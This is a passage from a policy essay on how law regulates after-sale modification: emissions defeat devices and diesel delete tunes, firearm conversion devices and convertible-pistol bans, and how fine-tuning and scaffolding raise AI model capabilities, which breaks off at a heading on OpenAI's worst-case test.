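The law makes exceptions for repairs and for some conversions to cleaner fuels, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7522*. A mechanic may remove an emission control to repair it, or to reach something behind it, as long as it works properly afterwards.

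The best-known defeat device came from a manufacturer, Volkswagen, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to criminal charges over devices meant to cheat emissions tests. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. A modifier's device usually has to keep the vehicle's own computer from detecting the modification, rather than cheat a test.

### How a diesel pickup loses its controls

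A modern diesel pickup sends some of its exhaust back through the engine so that fewer nitrogen oxides form. Filters and catalysts clean the rest of the exhaust. An onboard diagnostic system monitors this equipment and turns on the "check engine" light when something needs repair, so an owner generally can't remove the hardware without also changing the software.

A *delete tune* reprograms the engine and overrides the diagnostics, so the owner can replace the filters and catalysts with a hollow pipe without setting off a warning. Owners do this to avoid maintenance costs, gain power or use less fuel.

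In tests, the EPA found that trucks with all their controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before, depending on the driving cycle. Even a tune that left the filters and catalysts in place could triple a truck's nitrogen oxide emissions.

### California's executive orders

Many aftermarket parts aren't meant to defeat emissions controls, but a new air intake or a different engine setting can still raise emissions. Federal law leaves it to the maker to determine whether its part is legal. SEMA, the trade association for aftermarket companies, describes this as essentially self-certification.

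EPA's *Defeat Device and Tampering* (2020) lists three ways to show that a part is acceptable. The part can be identical in design and function to the one it replaces. The modified vehicle can pass the tests that the original manufacturer used. Or the maker can present an *executive order* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) covering that part on that vehicle.

California bans the sale and installation of parts that alter emission controls unless the California Air Resources Board (CARB) has exempted them by executive order. CARB's *Public Hearing to Consider Proposed Procedures for Exemption* (2020) explains the procedure, which the board later adopted. The maker chooses a category, such as air intakes or engine programmers, and lists the vehicles the part is for. It must then show, generally by testing a vehicle with the part fitted, that the part doesn't increase emissions or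 interfere with the vehicle's diagnostics. The part also must not make the emission controls wear out sooner.

An air intake usually needs less testing than a supercharger kit or new engine software. CARB can run its own tests to confirm the results and can audit parts later. The maker must label the part so technicians at California's periodic smog checks can look for the order number and see whether it covers the vehicle.

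Like aviation's approved model lists, an executive order can cover many vehicles without a test of each one, so it has a similar weakness. The Senate Committee on Environmental Quality's *SB 1069* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, points out that the same catalytic converter can perform differently on a Ford and a Chevrolet, or alongside other modified parts.

### The wait for approval

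Companies complain mainly about delay. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1069 (Grayson)* (2026) quotes SEMA's figure of 178 days for the average time from application to order. More recent applications have taken 8 to 11 months, and the worst more than 25 months. SEMA also says that it has completed over 800 applications for its members and helped with about half of all the orders CARB issued in the past eight years. If all 800 led to orders in that period, CARB issued roughly 200 orders a year.

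California had tried to fix the delays by adding six staff and charging applicants a fee, but later budget cuts removed some of the posts. In 2026 a state senator proposed giving CARB 30 days to check that an application was complete and 60 more to decide, with a refund of half the fee if it was late. CARB estimated that an April version of the bill would cost about $7.4 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1069 (Grayson)* (2026). The environmental committee warned in its analysis that tight deadlines could lead CARB to examine parts inadequately or to reject more of them out of caution.

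The legislature instead passed a law that lets companies sell parts conditionally while CARB finishes its review, Roberto (2026) reported in September in *California streamlines aftermarket emissions part approvals*. Under the version the Assembly committee analysed in June, only companies that already had ten executive orders qualified, and they had to submit complete test results. If CARB didn't respond within 30 business days, the part would automatically get conditional approval for up to two years. The company would have to keep sales records and pay for a recall if CARB ordered one.

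This is a sensible way to use a company's track record, but it may let some bad parts reach the road. A recall also depends on owners returning a part they may like.

### A second certifier

Until July 2026, the EPA recognised only CARB's certification of aftermarket parts. That month, EPA (2026) announced that it would also accept SEMA's certificates as proof of compliance with federal law. It called California's process faulty and said it took 12 to 18 months, which is longer than SEMA's own averages.

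The decision followed a presidential memorandum, the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, which argued that relying on California raised costs and let one state decide whether parts met federal law. Hughes (2026) saw the memorandum as mainly another attack on CARB in *Trump Claims 'Right To Repair' Victory*.

SEMA has a conflict of interest because its members include companies whose parts it certifies. The risk is smaller than it would be if SEMA relied on engineering opinion, since the modified vehicle must still pass the emissions tests used for the original. SEMA's laboratories already tested roughly 80% of the parts for which companies sought California orders. The biggest change is that a part can now meet the federal requirement without CARB staff reviewing the test results. Parts sold in California still need an order under state law.

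### Counting the deleted trucks

The EPA has no national estimate of how many vehicles people have tampered with. In 2020 it published a count of tampered diesel pickups, based on about five years of civil investigations. The count covered tampering from 2009 to 2019 and included only *full deletes*, in which someone had removed or disabled all the emission control hardware.

EPA investigators identified 57 product lines of delete tunes and found sales data for 45 of them. They assumed each sale meant one deleted truck, because makers generally lock a tune to one vehicle at a time. Some data came from the tunes' makers. For other products, the EPA had only distributors' records, so it assumed those records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales, depending on how many other sellers it could find. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and the assumed share was 50%, the EPA counted 2,000.

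The sales records alone accounted for 352,109 trucks. With the extrapolation, the total was 557,478, or about 15% of the diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later that were registered in 2016. The EPA then estimated the extra pollution:

excess emissions = number of trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile after tampering − emissions per mile before)

The tampering resulted in about 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over the trucks' remaining lives, or roughly one ton per truck. The EPA calculated that this was equivalent to adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the road.

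Over a third of the trucks in the headline figure were extrapolated from rough assumptions about shares, and some buyers may never have installed their tunes. But the count leaves out 12 product lines and all partial tampering, so the true number could well be higher. Even the 352,109 trucks in the sales records would be about 9% of the same fleet, a large share for a practice that has been illegal throughout.

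About half the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners deleted the emissions controls. That makes it less likely that most owners were dealing with worn-out equipment, although new systems can fail too.

### The enforcement drive

The EPA concentrated on companies that made and sold defeat devices, workshops that routinely removed emissions controls, and people who tampered with commercial fleets. This was practical because 28 manufacturers had supplied the tunes for all the trucks the EPA counted. The agency left much of the checking of individual vehicles to the states, many of which have their own laws against driving or selling tampered ones.

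EPA made stopping defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. In those years it concluded 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $320,000 per case, according to its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which led to $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison.

The EPA called this significant progress. But it reported cases and penalties without a new count of trucks with deleted emissions controls, so it is hard to tell how much tampering the campaign prevented. Some customers may have moved to sellers the agency hadn't reached.

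### The retreat from criminal cases

In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over aftermarket defeat devices and bring no more. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop pursuing such cases.

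The legal dispute is about the diagnostic software. Prosecutors had relied on a part of the Clean Air Act that makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device the law requires people to maintain. Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner appealing against a conviction, argued that the law doesn't require anyone to maintain a vehicle's diagnostic system, so tampering with it is only a civil offence. The Justice Department adopted this view before the appeal court had ruled.

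Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet emissions standards in everyday use as well as when new, and that the law required people to maintain the software in several respects. Andy Mergen, a former Justice Department lawyer, questioned whether the department had been rigorous enough in abandoning a position it had won with at trial.

Defenders of the change also argue that the prosecutions were unfair. Savage (2025), an environmental lawyer, told a House hearing that prosecutors had distorted the law to bring criminal cases against small businesses and individuals. The Justice Department said it wanted to avoid "overcriminalization", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). But not all the defendants were small. Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina seller, was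 fined $10 million in 2024. In March 2026 it was released early from probation and from its unpaid criminal fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026).

In July President Trump pardoned the company's owner, Aaron Rudolf, and eight other people, and said the government had persecuted them for "fixing their car". Carscoops' *Trump Pardons 9 Diesel Tuners For Deleting Emissions Controls* (2026) notes that this description was generous to some of them, whom prosecutors had accused of selling or installing products that disabled emission controls. Supporters of one of them, an Alaskan mechanic, said the controls are especially troublesome in extreme cold. Critics of the new policy replied that the equipment greatly reduces pollutants linked to serious illness.

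Both bans remain in force, and the EPA can still bring civil cases. The June memorandum asks it to consider giving low priority to cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. As worded, this does not protect an owner who deletes the controls or a company that sells the tune.

Access to repair information and tools is a less drastic answer to owners' complaints about repairs. The Clean Air Act already requires manufacturers to provide the information needed to diagnose and repair emission controls, and EPA's *Freedom to Fix* says they must also offer their specialist tools for sale. Owners who can get a faulty system fixed cheaply have less reason to remove it.

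### Vehicles that resist tampering

Regulators can also require manufacturers to make tampering harder or less rewarding. Many diesel trucks need exhaust fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. If the fluid runs out, the truck's software limits the engine's power, so the driver has a strong reason to refill the tank.

In July 2026 the EPA proposed removing these power limits. It had said that problems with exhaust fluid were harming truckers and farmers. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), filed by the environmental group NRDC and seven others, objected that this would encourage tampering and leave no real safeguard. The groups estimated that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution between 2027 and 2055 would cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths. The 2% is an assumption, but the groups said the EPA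 had made no estimate of its own. Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, reported that the proposal was still not final in mid-November.

The European Union places a broader duty on makers of mopeds and of all but the most powerful class of motorcycles. Regulation 168/2013 requires them to build in features that prevent changes to the engine and transmission that would make the vehicle less safe, particularly by raising its speed or power, or that would harm the environment. The usual worry is speed, because mopeds are legally limited to 45 km/h but some can go considerably faster once a rider removes a restriction.

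Under an earlier directive, from 1997, for example, manufacturers of some mopeds had to attach the engine's intake pipe with bolts that break on removal or need special tools. This discourages an owner with ordinary tools, but it does less to stop a company that sells a complete replacement part. Once one seller finds a way round the protection on a popular model, every owner of that model can buy the solution.

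The EU renewed the duty in 2013, which suggests that lawmakers still thought tuning was a problem, but this is weak evidence of how well the older features had worked. Roadside checks would provide better evidence if they compared how often police found tuning on mopeds built before and after each set of rules.

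## Firearms law on conversion parts and convertible guns

European law requires moped manufacturers to design their products to resist modification, and a few American states now require something similar of pistol manufacturers. Older firearms laws address illegal conversion in other ways. Some treat the conversion part itself as a weapon, and others classify a product by how easily someone could turn it into something more dangerous.

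### A part that is legally a machine gun

A semi-automatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, while an automatic one keeps firing as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. Section 5845(b) of Title 26 of the US Code, published by GovInfo, defines a machine gun as any weapon, even a pistol, that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The definition includes weapons designed to do this and weapons that someone can readily restore to doing it. It also covers several things that can't fire at all:

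- the frame or receiver of a machine gun, which is the part that holds the rest together
- any single part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun
- any combination of parts designed and intended for that purpose
- any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person has them all

A conversion device is therefore legally a machine gun on its own, even if its owner has no gun to put it in. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone installed it.

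The words "solely and exclusively" protect companies whose ordinary parts a criminal might use in a conversion. This test is narrower than the Clean Air Act's test for defeat devices, which can cover parts with other effects. But the words don't apply to combinations of parts, so a seller can't necessarily escape the gun law by splitting a device into several harmless-looking pieces.

Since 1934, federal law has required owners of machine guns to register them. In 1986, Congress banned civilians from possessing any machine gun not lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year. A civilian therefore cannot legally own a newly made conversion device, and possessing one can lead to up to ten years in prison. Unlike aviation law, this law gives civilians no way to get such a modification approved.

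In October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration requirements for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*). The 1986 ban is a separate provision, so this policy does not by itself make a new conversion device legal.

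### What the federal counts show

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) recovered 5,454 conversion devices between 2017 and 2021. That was 570% more than in the previous five years, according to Everytown, a gun-control group that cites ATF figures. The Justice Department later reported that annual recoveries rose 784%, from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

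These counts include only devices that officers found and recognised, so they are weak evidence of how many are in circulation. Police also send details of guns recovered in crimes to an ATF centre in West Virginia, where contractors try to trace each gun's origin. CBS News reports that ATF added a separate category for conversion devices to this tracing system only in 2023. Police in Minnesota asked for traces on 26 machine guns in 2022 and 30 in 2023. Tracing usually relies on a serial number, which illegal devices generally lack, so the system is much better at finding the original buyer of a pistol than the source of the device that converted it.

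Greater awareness among police probably explains some of the increase. But recoveries had already multiplied before 2023, so the new category can't explain most of it.

Conversion devices made up more than half of the illegal firearms that ATF recovered in its trafficking investigations, according to *NEW ATF REPORT* by Giffords, another gun-control group. The share is high partly because the law counts each device as a firearm, so a box of 50 devices adds as much to the total as 50 rifles.

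Many conversion devices have come from abroad, especially China, in small parcels ordered online. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Massachusetts announced that they had seized more than 350 website domains used to sell conversion devices and silencers from China. The Justice Department set up a task force on conversion devices that month.

Seizing websites and parcels does much less to stop people from 3D-printing devices at home. A printed device never has to cross a border or pass through a shop, so the authorities may have no chance to intercept it before someone uses it. In one case ATF describes, investigators found several rifle conversion devices alongside printed frames and receivers and a complete printed pistol, which ATF's technical staff confirmed was a working firearm.

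The law treats the part as a weapon, which makes prosecution simpler, but recoveries rose sharply even though these devices were all already illegal. The ban may still have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been. The federal figures end in 2023, too early to measure the task force's effect.

### Fast fire that is not automatic

Some products let a semi-automatic gun fire nearly as fast as a machine gun without clearly meeting the definition of one. A *bump stock* is a replacement rifle stock that uses the gun's recoil to help the shooter fire rapidly. ATF had said for years that most models were legal. It reversed that position in 2018, after a gunman using bump stocks killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas, and told owners to destroy the devices or hand them in.

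In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ATF had exceeded its authority. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger. The majority also thought the rifle didn't fire "automatically", because the shooter had to keep applying pressure with the other hand. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the shooter performs one continuous act and gets a stream of bullets, which is what Congress wanted to prevent.

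The majority's reading fits the words of the statute better, although the dissent raises a fair concern about the danger. Congress defined the weapon by what the trigger does, not by the rate of fire, so a designer can produce much of the same effect with a different mechanism. Congress could close this gap by amending the definition, as Justice Alito noted in his concurrence. Some states already ban devices that raise a gun's rate of fire, whatever the trigger does.

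A similar dispute arose over *forced-reset triggers*, which reset themselves after each shot and allow much faster shooting. ATF had considered devices that work similarly to be machine guns since at least 1975, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Takes Action to Protect Federal Firearm Safety Measures*. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sided with the government at a preliminary stage of its case against Rare Breed Triggers, the best-known seller. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas held that the triggers were not machine guns and barred ATF from enforcing its view against certain parties.

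The Justice Department settled with Rare Breed in May 2025 instead of pursuing its appeals. It agreed to stop enforcing the machine-gun law against these triggers and to return those it had taken. Rare Breed agreed not to design one for pistols and to enforce its patents against companies that copied its product. The government thus relies on a private company's patents to limit the spread of the design, without a ruling that the product is illegal. This limit lasts only until the patents expire, and it depends on Rare Breed's willingness to sue its imitators.

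Several states sued in June 2025 to stop the federal government from returning the triggers (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Sues Trump Administration*, 2025). They withdrew their request for an emergency order after the government gave assurances that it would not send triggers into states that ban them (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Blocks the Return and Sales of Machine Gun Conversion*). The same product can therefore be legal in one state and a banned weapon in another.

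### Britain's test for convertible products

British law also looks at the product before anyone has changed it. Under the Firearms Act 1982, an imitation gun counts as a real one if it looks like a firearm and is "readily convertible" into one. It is readily convertible if both of these conditions hold:

- the person doing the conversion needs no special skill in making or adapting firearms
- the work needs only tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes

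The test is how much effort conversion takes, so the seller's intentions don't matter. An accused person has a defence if they can show that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation was convertible. Since 2017 it has also been a crime to possess articles intending to use them to convert an imitation illegally, which lets police act against a workshop before it has produced a gun.

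In 2025 the British authorities used the test against *top-venting blank-firing pistols*, which release the gas from a blank cartridge through the top. Adults had been able to buy brightly coloured ones without a licence, and people use them for purposes such as dog training and theatre. Criminals had been converting them to fire live ammunition. After tests, the National Crime Agency announced that models from four Turkish brands were readily convertible and therefore already illegal. That February, police in England and Wales held an amnesty that let owners hand them in without being prosecuted for possession. Anyone who kept one afterwards risked up to ten years in prison.

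The main advantage of a general test is that Parliament did not have to pass a new law naming the pistols. The British test can also become stricter without an amendment, because the tools people commonly have at home change. The disadvantage is that a product can be on sale for years before anyone in authority tests it. Buyers who had acted in good faith then learned that they owned an illegal firearm.

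### Technical rules in the European Union

The European Union sets design rules for alarm and signal weapons, which include blank-firing pistols. It amended its firearms directive in 2017 because criminals were buying these weapons in countries with lax rules, converting them, and moving them across borders. A more detailed directive followed in 2019. The weapons must be unable to fire live ammunition and must be designed so that people can't convert them to do so with ordinary tools. Their main parts must not be usable in a real firearm, and any attempt to remove or alter the barrel must ruin the weapon. If a weapon doesn't meet the specification, member states must treat it as a firearm.

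A manufacturer can check its design against these rules before it starts production, which is harder with Britain's test. But a detailed specification covers the conversion methods known when it was written. If criminals find another method, a product may comply and still be easy to convert. The EU reduces this risk by combining the specific requirements with the general one about ordinary tools.

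### Parts kits at the Supreme Court

The American Gun Control Act of 1968 has a convertibility test for ordinary firearms. Its definition covers any weapon, including a starter gun, that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition determines who needs a dealer's licence, which guns need serial numbers and when a buyer must pass a background check.

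Some companies sold kits of gun parts, without serial numbers or background checks, that buyers could finish at home. Police submitted about 1,600 of these homemade guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated some of these kits, and some unfinished frames and receivers, as firearms. A Texas district court struck the rule down in June 2023, and an appeals court largely agreed that November. The Justice Department's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* reproduces both opinions.

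The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an incomplete one, as when a writer asks a friend to read an unfinished novel. At least one kit contained everything the buyer needed and took about 20 minutes to complete, so he found it reasonable to call it a weapon. The statute also mentions starter guns, which he took to show that Congress meant to cover some objects that could not yet fire a bullet.

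The decision was limited because the challengers had attacked the whole rule before ATF applied it to particular products. They lost once the Court found that the rule could lawfully cover some products. Other kits may need so much more work to complete that they fall outside the law.

The machine-gun definition, by contrast, covers a weapon that someone can "readily restore" to automatic fire but has no equivalent wording for one that someone can readily convert. A semi-automatic pistol that has never been automatic therefore doesn't count as a machine gun just because a cheap device would make it fire automatically.

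In 1982, ATF ruled that certain semi-automatic pistols and carbines were machine guns under that definition because their design features made automatic fire possible after a simple modification. ATF applied the rulings only to guns made after specified dates, so owners could keep older ones, but manufacturers had to change their designs. The agency has not issued a similar ruling on the Glock pistols in the current dispute.

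### The lawsuits against Glock

Glock, an Austrian company with an American subsidiary, makes some of the most popular pistols in the United States. People convert them with small devices called *Glock switches*. Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, saying city police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years. Minnesota and New Jersey sued in December 2024, followed by Maryland and Baltimore in February 2025. The plaintiffs argue that Glock has long known about the problem and could have changed the pistols' design.

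The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal law, shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception applies if a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of firearms and the violation contributed to the harm. Several states have passed laws that may fit this exception. For example, California's Firearm Industry Responsibility Act allows civil suits against companies that deal in "abnormally dangerous" firearm products, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee.

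The Supreme Court showed in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) that gun makers have strong federal protection from lawsuits. It unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against several American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales to traffickers. Knowing that some customers would misuse their products was not enough to count as aiding those sales. The suits against Glock rely more on state law and on the pistol's design, so the ruling in Mexico's case does not settle them.

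### California's law and Glock's redesign

California's AB 1127, which took effect for dealers on 1 July 2026, makes a pistol's design a condition of sale. According to the official summary published by CalMatters, the law covers any semi-automatic pistol that has a *cruciform trigger bar*, a cross-shaped part of the firing mechanism, and can be readily converted with a device "by hand or with common household tools". The conversion requirement resembles Britain's test, but the trigger bar requirement limits the law to one kind of mechanism.

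Dealers who break the rule can lose their licences. The law doesn't ban possession, and private owners can still sell these pistols to each other through a licensed dealer. Dealers can also sell stock they received before 2026 and continue to supply law enforcement.

AB 1127 is meant to push manufacturers to redesign their pistols. According to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a company can sell its pistols again once they no longer accept the devices, provided they otherwise comply with California law. That law generally bars dealers from selling new models that aren't on the state's roster of approved handguns, and a redesign that satisfies AB 1127 won't necessarily get a pistol onto the roster.

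Glock announced in October 2025, within weeks of the California law, that it would discontinue many of its existing models and introduce a new "V" series. The company said this would simplify its range, but reviewers reported internal changes aimed at existing conversion devices. The timing suggests that legal pressure had some effect. It is less clear how long the benefit will last, since people who design conversion devices can study the new pistols too. Developers who try to make AI models tamper-resistant face the same difficulty.

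Even a perfect redesign would reduce conversions slowly, because Glock has sold pistols in the United States for decades and people who want to convert one can look for an older gun. None of the new state laws takes the older guns from their owners. AB 1127 has been in force for only a few months, so it is too early to measure any effect on shootings or recoveries.

### Connecticut and Maryland

Connecticut and Maryland passed similar laws in May 2026. Connecticut's ban was due to start on 1 October and covered newly manufactured pistols. According to Rifle Configurator, a gun website, owners could keep the pistols they already had without registering them.

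Glock argued in a lawsuit that Connecticut's law should not apply to its pistols and that, if it did, the wording was unconstitutionally vague (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). It also complained that state officials gave no clear answer when it asked whether certain models were illegal (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). Rifle Configurator, by contrast, told readers that the ban covered every standard Glock. A company can't be expected to redesign a product to comply with a law if nobody will tell it whether the new version complies.

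Maryland's SB 334 partly addresses this problem. It requires the state police to publish a list of prohibited pistols, as the NRA (2026) and other gun-rights groups acknowledge in their complaint. Starting 1 January 2027, the law bans both dealers and private individuals from buying or selling the listed pistols. It passed the state senate by 28 votes to 16 and the house by 92 to 39, according to CAT Outdoors' *The Strongest Argument Against Maryland's Glock Ban*. Existing owners can keep their pistols, and the law exempts current and retired police officers and members of the military.

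### Who should answer for an illegal change

Supporters of these laws argue that only the maker can fix the problem at its source. Police have to find each device separately, but a single design change affects every pistol the company sells afterwards. In a press release from the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2025), Catherine Stefani, a legislator who backed AB 1127, accused manufacturers of looking the other way while people turned their guns into machine guns. Other companies sell semi-automatic pistols with different mechanisms, so the law requires something that some companies already know how to make.

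Opponents reply that the device and the conversion are already serious crimes, and that the pistol is legal and works as its maker intended. Mark Pennak, president of the gun-rights group Maryland Shall Issue, said Maryland's law punishes dealers and law-abiding buyers for what criminals do (The Baltimore Focal, *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols*, 2026). The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, says these pistols are among the best-selling handguns in the country and that people buy them for self-defence (The Shooting Wire, *NSSF Will Challenge Connecticut's Unconstitutional Ban on Popular Striker-Fired Handguns*, 2026).

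Shadow Systems, a smaller manufacturer that has joined Glock in suing Maryland, says California's law cost it 11% of its business, or nearly $3.8 million a year. A small company may find it harder than Glock to pay for a new design.

Another objection is that almost any gun can be altered illegally. Anyone with a saw can shorten a rifle's barrel, yet few people would blame the rifle's maker. This is a good argument against making ease of conversion the only test. It is a weaker argument against a law aimed at a particular mechanism, because pistol makers have alternative designs, whereas no manufacturer can make a barrel that nobody can cut. The case for holding a maker responsible is strongest when the illegal change is common, the result is much more dangerous than the original, and a practical redesign would prevent it. The federal recoveries are evidence that conversion is common, but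 the new pistols have not been on the market long enough to establish that a practical redesign would prevent it.

### The court challenges in late 2026

American courts also have to consider the constitutional right to keep and bear arms. Under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a state must show that a gun restriction is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulation, and showing that the restriction would save lives is not enough.

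The US Justice Department sued California on 1 July 2026, the day AB 1127 took effect, challenging both that law and the state's handgun roster, according to *DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns* (2026). The department relied on a law normally used against patterns of police misconduct. Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to suspend the ban. In *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, an article on a gun-rights website, Edwards (2026) reports that the judge thought the gun-rights claim might have merit but called the government's legal route "not obviously sound". The judge also noted that Californians could still acquire the pistols in several ways.

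In Connecticut, Judge Kari Dooley blocked the ban on 30 September, hours before it was due to begin. Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, reports that the state had not explained to the judge's satisfaction why a pistol made that day needed no regulation while an identical one made the next day was too dangerous to sell. The order is temporary (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*), and the state says it will keep defending the law.

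On its own, the judge's point about dates would count against many safety rules. Aviation regulators routinely apply new standards to new designs and leave older aircraft under the old ones, and ATF's 1982 rulings on convertible guns made the same kind of distinction. But those rules did not have to pass the historical test in *Bruen*, which puts the burden on the state.

Days later, Judge Richard Bennett reached the opposite result in Maryland. According to Edwards (2026), in *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*, Bennett found that the law fitted a tradition of restricting excessively dangerous weapons, and that the country's founders could not have foreseen a pistol that a 3D-printed device turns into a combat weapon. The regional appeals court had already upheld Maryland's ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, a precedent that helped the state. In November, Glock,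 Shadow Systems and others filed another suit against the Maryland law, arguing that the Constitution protects any weapon in common use for lawful purposes.

By early December 2026, California's ban was in force, Connecticut's was on hold and Maryland's was due to start in January. The Supreme Court has heard arguments in *Grant v. Higgins*, a challenge to Connecticut's ban on AR-15 rifles, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Attorney General Tong Releases Statement Following US Supreme Court Oral Arguments*. If the Court rules that states can't ban a semi-automatic rifle in common use, states will find it harder to defend a ban on popular pistols, even one that would stop applying to any maker that changed the design.

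## What fine-tuning and scaffolding do to an AI model

The same fine-tuning or scaffolding can improve one AI model a lot and barely affect another, whereas a conversion device has one known effect on a pistol. A regulator therefore can't judge a change to an AI model by the type of change alone.

### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare modifications. Ten extra points on a maths test may mean more or less than ten extra points on a general knowledge test. They therefore translated each improvement into *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

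compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the base model. C′ is the compute needed to train an unmodified model that scores as well as the modified one. If a tool makes a model score as well as one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

Most of the modifications reviewed in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and for many the figure was more than 20. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took more than 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training, so it would barely count towards a legal threshold based on training compute. Some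 other methods needed no extra training but made the model about 100 times as expensive to run.

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often calculate only a lower bound from published results. A gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others. One fine-tuning method produced a gain above 3,900 in following instructions but none on many other language tests.

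### How much scaffolding adds

The more recent *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares scaffolds directly by their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolding by outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

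Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a more controlled experiment. ("Harness" is another word for scaffolding.) They gave three models the same 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each, with three levels of scaffolding. The minimal version did not even retry a failed tool call. The improved version did, and it also selected the most relevant information for the model. The full version added checks on the model's work and could return to an earlier point after a mistake. The models solved these shares of the tasks:

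| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Better scaffolding added 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models made a difference of at most 5 points. The difference between models was small partly because the researchers chose models of similar ability. A different model came first at each level, although some of the leads are so small that they could be due to chance.

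*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a larger effect when testing five models on questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice among three scaffolds changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points. This excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so scaffold structure may not fully explain the differences.

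Other studies found much smaller gains. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither product performed significantly better than METR's scaffolds. METR noted that people normally use these products interactively, whereas in its tests the AI works alone.

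*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. But Kimi K3 still used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of up to 40-fold in text use, with success rates for the same model no more than 8 points apart.

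Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different baselines. Zhang and colleagues started from a deliberately bare scaffold, while METR compared scaffolds that already worked well. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a scaffold that made them plan may have replaced planning they could otherwise have done themselves. All these studies compare one scaffold with another. A model with no tools couldn't attempt most of the tasks, so scaffolding contributes more in total than any of these differences show.

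### OpenAI's worst-case test

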